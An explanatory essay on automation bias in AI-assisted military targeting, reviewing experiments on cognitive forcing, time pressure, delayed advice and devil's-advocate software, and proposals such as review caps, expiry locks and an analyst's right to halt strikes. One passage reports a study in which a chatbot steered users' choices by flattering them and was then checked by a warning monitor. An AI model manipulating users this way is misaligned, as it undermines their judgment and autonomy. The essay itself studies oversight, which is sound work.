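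When the AI's advice was wrong, 27 percent of people with cognitive forcing picked the right ingredient to remove, compared with 8 percent of people who saw the advice without it. Over all the questions, however, the two groups scored nearly the same, at 56 and 57 percent. Those totals imply that people with cognitive forcing did slightly worse when the advice was right, at roughly 67 percent against 72. An officer might accept that trade-off, because doubting a correct recommendation about a parked vehicle usually causes a delay, while accepting a wrong one may kill a family. But people with no AI were right on 49 percent of the questions where the AI's advice was wrong, so cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

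Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A force that chose its software based on officers' preferences could easily pick a less safe design.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of a deadline on how 316 civilians used advice, which none of the military experiments did. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens using a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. Half the participants saw a clock with a recommended limit of one minute per patient.

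| | Followed second-best or wrong advice | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first, no clock | 41% | 76 | 77% |
| Advice first, with clock | 59% | 41 | 74% |
| Own decision first, no clock | 36% | 79 | 79% |
| Own decision first, with clock | 44% | 55 | 76% |

Time pressure made people follow bad advice much more often when they saw the advice first. This supports the link between time pressure and automation bias that Horowitz and Kahn had taken as established. Deciding before seeing the advice removed more than half of the increase but took hurried people 14 seconds longer per puzzle. One person working this way finishes about 65 puzzles an hour, compared with 88 when the advice comes first. A headquarters that adopted the measure without reducing the flow of targets would lose a quarter of its review capacity, and the pressure to hurry would return.

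Average accuracy under time pressure hardly differed between the two designs. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice seems to have helped the people who relied on the AI most. On hard puzzles, their accuracy was 70 percent when they decided first and 55 percent when the advice came first, while the other half of the participants gained nothing from deciding first. Swaroop and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs another test. They also found that people who relied heavily on the AI early in the session usually did so later too. Software could therefore identify which users to slow down, although officers who knew it was scoring them might start disagreeing with the AI just to appear independent.

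In another experiment, with 159 people, the researchers switched the clock on and off. Participants who had worked under the clock kept working quickly after it was gone. If officers behave the same way, giving them more time after a hurried period will not necessarily make them careful again.

### Slower advice and longer looks

Designers can also delay the advice without requiring anything from the user. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, varied the speed of an algorithm that helped people with simple visual tasks. When the algorithm was slower, people followed it more if it was good and somewhat less if it was bad, which is a better result than general distrust. Interviews suggested that people had often used the wait to compare their own estimate with the algorithm's.

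A delay can also raise or lower users' opinion of the software. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human predictions* (2020) reports that people trust an algorithm less when it is slow, apparently because they expect prediction to be easy for a machine. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* warns that people may instead take a long wait as a sign of quality. Either effect could mislead an officer, since an artificial pause carries no information about the target. A 30-second wait on each of 60 files would also add half an hour to the work.

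Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, gave people more time to decide after they had seen an AI's advice. They trained 47 participants to predict whether a student would pass a course, told them that the AI was 85 percent accurate, and then reversed some of its correct predictions. Participants disagreed with these false predictions 48 percent of the time when they had ten seconds to decide, and 67 percent of the time when they had 25 seconds. On the other questions, they disagreed with the AI about a tenth of the time, however long they had. Extra time helped participants when they knew something that contradicted the advice, but an officer looking at a mislabelled image may not have such knowledge.

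Because time is limited, the researchers next tried varying it with the AI's confidence. In an experiment with 479 people, some participants got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and ten when it was high. With this schedule alone, they got 37.5 percent of the questions right when the AI was unsure and wrong, about the same as people whose time was constant or random. The figure rose to 43.8 percent when the screen also showed whether the AI's confidence was low or high.

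Rastogi and colleagues did not test the label by itself, so the improvement may have come from the label as much as from the time. Overall accuracy stayed at about 61 or 62 percent in every group, including the people who worked without AI. Participants who got the unexplained schedule also agreed with the AI less often when it was confident, possibly because the long pauses had drawn their attention to the AI's weaknesses. A force that tried this with officers would have to tell them why some files stay open longer.

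### When more effort does not help

Later experiments give less support to the idea that making people work harder makes them judge better. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices, for instance by flattering them. Without a warning, people went along with it 71.7 percent of the time. A short warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7 percent. A group that got the same warning but also had to write a reply to it did not do detectably better than people with no warning.

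Each group had only 30 people, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. The researchers suggest that writing may have used up attention people needed to examine the chatbot's message, though they did not measure attention. They also cite an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental-health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing did not protect people from biased AI advice.

The plain warning worked, even though people did not report being more aware that they were being manipulated. It may have steered them much as the chatbot did, but in a safer direction. A force that added such a monitor to its targeting software would have to test the monitor too.

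*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested AI explanations with part of the reasoning left out, so that users would have to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Someone who can see the whole reasoning for a route can add up the distances and find the mistake. Requiring an officer to type "I have considered civilian harm" before approving a strike adds work without giving the officer any new information.

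### Software that argues the other side

Hiding or delaying a recommendation does not help an officer whose screen shows only one building. To address Talbert's triage trap, software has to give the officer more to consider. One design plays devil's advocate, arguing against the AI's recommendation, the user's answer or a group's majority view. Another presents the evidence for and against each option. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes a system of this second type, which searched biomedical papers for evidence for and against an AI's suggestion. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that decision aids stop making recommendations and instead supply evidence about whichever options the user is considering.

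At the farmhouse, such a screen might list the vehicle's outline as evidence that it is a launcher, and the pipes stacked beside it as evidence that it is a farm truck. It would also show holding fire as an option and list the aircraft that could keep watch.

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people often make poor devil's advocates because they struggle to argue convincingly for something they do not believe. Software does not have this difficulty, and the paper describes an earlier experiment in which a language model challenged groups that were predicting risks and improved their decisions under the right conditions.

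In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior members of a group felt less isolated when software also questioned the majority. "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion," one said. But participants described its effect on the decisions as subtle, and another junior member thought it was not worth the energy if the result would be the same. In a headquarters, the software might help a lieutenant who has doubts but doesn't want to be the first to voice them. It might also make it easy for a colonel to dismiss those doubts as the kind the software always raises.

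In the test closest to military work, 156 participants did cyber-intelligence tasks with AI support. One group got questions that challenged their conclusions, another got help generating alternative scenarios, a third got help reasoning about probabilities, and a fourth got no aid. The questions worked best, raising accuracy by 13 percentage points over no aid, and they helped more when the material was ambiguous. The standardised effect was about twice the largest that Buçinca and colleagues found for cognitive forcing. This is encouraging, but with roughly 39 people per group, the effect could easily shrink if the test were repeated with working staff and a queue of files.

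When software generates arguments against a strike, their quality depends on the information it has. At Minab, such software would have needed more than the target database, such as recent images or public maps.

All of these trials also used questions with right answers. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College essay, borrows a distinction between puzzles, which more data can solve, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. Proportionality is closer to a mystery. Pfaff recommends systems that make uncertainty visible, partly because people tend to watch most carefully when software fails fairly often. This is a proposal, and it's hard to see how an experimenter testing it would score officers' proportionality decisions, except by checking whether they had noticed the relevant facts and could give reasons.

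### Five reviewers and sixty targets

Suppose 60 targets arrive each hour and five reviewers have 300 minutes between them to review them. If they divide the time equally, each target gets five minutes. A commander who thinks this is too short for dangerous cases might give 30 minutes each to the six targets with the highest expected civilian harm. That would leave 120 minutes for the other 54, or about 2.2 minutes each.

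The flaw is that the staff can pick the six only by what the files contain. If a file mistakenly lists a school as a naval building, its casualty estimate will be low, so the staff will put it in the fast group and it will lose more than half of its review time.

How good does the sorting have to be? Assume that a review lasting t minutes catches a serious error with probability 1 − exp(−t/10). A 30-minute review then catches 95 percent of errors, a five-minute review 39 percent and a 2.2-minute review 20 percent. If a share f of the faulty files goes into the slow group, the staff catch this share of all errors:

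0.95f + 0.20(1 − f)

Sorting catches more than the 39 percent of errors caught with equal time only if f, the share of faulty files placed in the slow group, is above about 26 percent. Picking the six files at random would put 10 percent of the faulty ones in the slow group, and the staff would catch about 27 percent of errors. The curve is assumed, but whenever the first few minutes of a review catch the most errors, sorting has to beat chance by some margin to improve on equal time.

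Sorting by the AI's confidence has the same weakness, because it gives people the least time for the AI's confident mistakes. In the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, the questions behind those mistakes were also the hardest for people. Without AI, people got only 30 percent of them right, compared with 62 percent of the questions that the AI got wrong with low confidence. The researchers advise keeping some human review of confident predictions in case the confidence is misplaced.

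A better rule would sort targets by weaknesses in their files as well as by expected harm. An old record, a single source or a mismatch with a public map would each send a target to the slow group. The school in Minab would have met at least two of these criteria. Staff could also pick one fast file an hour at random and give it the full 30 minutes. This would take about half a minute from each of the other fast files, and after a few days the command would have some idea of how often its sorting failed.

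The commander could also postpone targets. Holding back 30 of the 54 fast files would leave 24 to review in the 120 minutes available, or five minutes each. The six dangerous targets keep their half-hour and no review gets shorter, but the force makes 30 fewer decisions that hour. If most of the 30 are fixed buildings, the delay should do the force little harm.

### Caps, approval levels and expiry dates

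A cap on targets per reviewer would make postponing some reviews routine, though no armed force appears to have published a trial of one. When too many aircraft are heading for one part of the sky, air traffic managers protect controllers from overload by holding some planes on the ground, where waiting is safe. A targeting cap would likewise have to limit how many files enter the queue, because if it limited only approvals, reviewers would still have to rush through the same number of files.

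Armed forces have long required more senior approval for strikes expected to cause more harm. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that they proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all of them were approved. The rule may still have saved lives if planners redesigned strikes to stay under the limit or never proposed the worst ones. But requiring approval doesn't guarantee that the approver will judge the strike independently, and the rule works only if the casualty estimate is right.

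An expiry date would depend on the age of the intelligence, regardless of the estimate. Once the date passed, the software would lock the target until somebody checked it again, whereas commanders at Minab were able to bypass the warnings. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) advises commanders to ask how often a system's data are updated, but they could skip that question more easily than they could get past a lock. American courts already apply the same principle to search warrants, which federal officers must carry out within 14 days at most because the facts that justified the search may change.

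A medical trial that Brian Strom and colleagues reported in 2010 gives some idea of what a lock can do. It tested a nearly absolute computer block against prescribing two drugs that interact dangerously when taken together. Clinicians gave up the order 57 percent of the time with the block, compared with 13.5 percent under usual practice. However, the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. A targeting lock could do similar harm if it held up a strike on a launcher that was about to fire. Setting different age limits for different kinds of information would reduce the danger. The location of a launcher may be out of date in minutes, while the use of a building might need checking every few months and again just before a strike.

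### People who can stop a strike

Armed forces have also tried giving civilian-harm specialists a role in targeting. The Pentagon's 2022 plan on civilian harm included such specialists and called for steps to counter confirmation bias. The department later cut most of the posts before anyone had published a measure of their effect. Unlike a colleague told to play devil's advocate, a specialist has a real duty to look for civilians. To be independent, the specialist also needs separate sources and a superior who is not responsible for the number of strikes.

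Stricter rules have a somewhat better record. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who led NATO's forces in Afghanistan, restricted air strikes on homes. The UN counted 359 civilians killed in air strikes that year, down from 552 in 2008. Other things changed too, but these deaths fell while the war as a whole was getting worse.

A reviewer also needs to be able to refuse a strike without ruining their own career. Soldiers already have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, but doubts about a target rarely make an order clearly unlawful. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the target databases did not have the embassy's current location. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, later testified that an intelligence officer had doubted the target and tried to warn the military by telephone, but the officer had no power to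 hold the strike.

Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied US Navy aircraft carriers in the 1980s, reported that even the lowest-ranking person on the flight deck could suspend flight operations at once. Sailors were not punished for stopping operations in error, and were often praised publicly when they were right. A targeting staff could copy this rule by letting any analyst freeze a planned strike until a named officer answers the analyst's objection in writing.

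An analyst who stops a strike may never learn whether the building was a school or a headquarters, and may gain a reputation for obstruction. This is a reason to practise such decisions in exercises, where the organisers know what each building is. They could hide a school in a list of military sites and score a team for finding it, asking for more information and stopping the strike. Defense One (2026) quotes Horowitz as saying that training to reduce automation bias in military personnel "could be effective". Kahn adds that doctrine and training give armed forces unusual control over how their people use technology.

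Rewarding restraint in a real war is harder. In 2010 NATO commanders in Afghanistan considered honouring soldiers for "courageous restraint". Some soldiers and veterans objected that hesitation could get people killed, and no medal was created.

### Emergencies, habits and shortcuts

Any of these measures could fail when someone really has to fire immediately, when staff have used it for months, or when a superior wants to bypass it.

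| Measure | In urgent self-defence | After months of use | How people could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the advice | Too slow for an incoming missile | Officers enter "unsure" every time | Ask a colleague what the software recommends |
| Delay the advice | Dangerous if the advice is a warning of attack | The wait becomes time for other work | Switch the delay off |
| More time where the model is unsure | Needs an exemption | Officers treat short reviews as proof of safety | Adjust the confidence threshold |
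| Arguments against a strike | Only if short enough to read | Objections start to look alike | Approve without reading |
| Cap on targets per reviewer | Urgent targets jump the queue | Holds up well, since it asks nothing of attention | Count several buildings as one target |
| Higher approval for greater harm | Needs authority delegated in advance | Senior approval becomes routine | Lower the casualty estimate |
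| Expiry date | Recent sightings meet it automatically | Staff renew records in bulk | Change the date without a new check |
| Civilian-harm reviewer | Can advise on the rules beforehand | The reviewer may come to think like the team | Leave the post empty |
| Right to refuse | Must not stop people defending themselves | Fades if nobody uses it | Transfer the person who refused |
| Exercises that reward stopping | Should include real attacks | Teams learn the organisers' tricks | Reward speed in real operations |

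Self-defence is the best reason for an exemption from the normal checks, which also makes it the most tempting to misuse, as Colonel Klein's false declaration at Kunduz showed. A force could let an officer skip the checks after recording who is under threat and by when they would be attacked. Someone outside the operation would read these entries afterwards. Making an entry would add a few seconds in a genuine emergency, and having it on record would make a false claim harder to defend. When a missile will land within a minute, even a few seconds is too long, so commanders have to decide beforehand when a crew may fire.

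People habituate most to warnings that are usually irrelevant. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were sensible, and that is how people learn to ignore the other alerts too. Headquarters staff would probably learn to ignore an alert that appeared on every record more than a year old. An alert that appeared only when an old record conflicted with a recent image would be rarer and more worth reading.

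People are also more likely to miss errors when they are rare. In a simulated baggage search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7 percent of the target objects when half the bags contained one, but 30 percent when one bag in a hundred did. Airports deal with this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. A targeting staff could similarly plant false files in its queue, if the software made it impossible to send one to a weapon. The staff would get regular practice at finding errors, and the command would learn how many they miss.

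Pressure from superiors is the hardest kind to design against because they usually control the settings. A commander who wants 1,000 targets can raise the cap, shorten the delay or declare an emergency. A rule could require a named officer to give a reason for each change, with a copy sent to an inspector outside the command. The commander could still change the settings, but could not later blame the software for allowing too little time.
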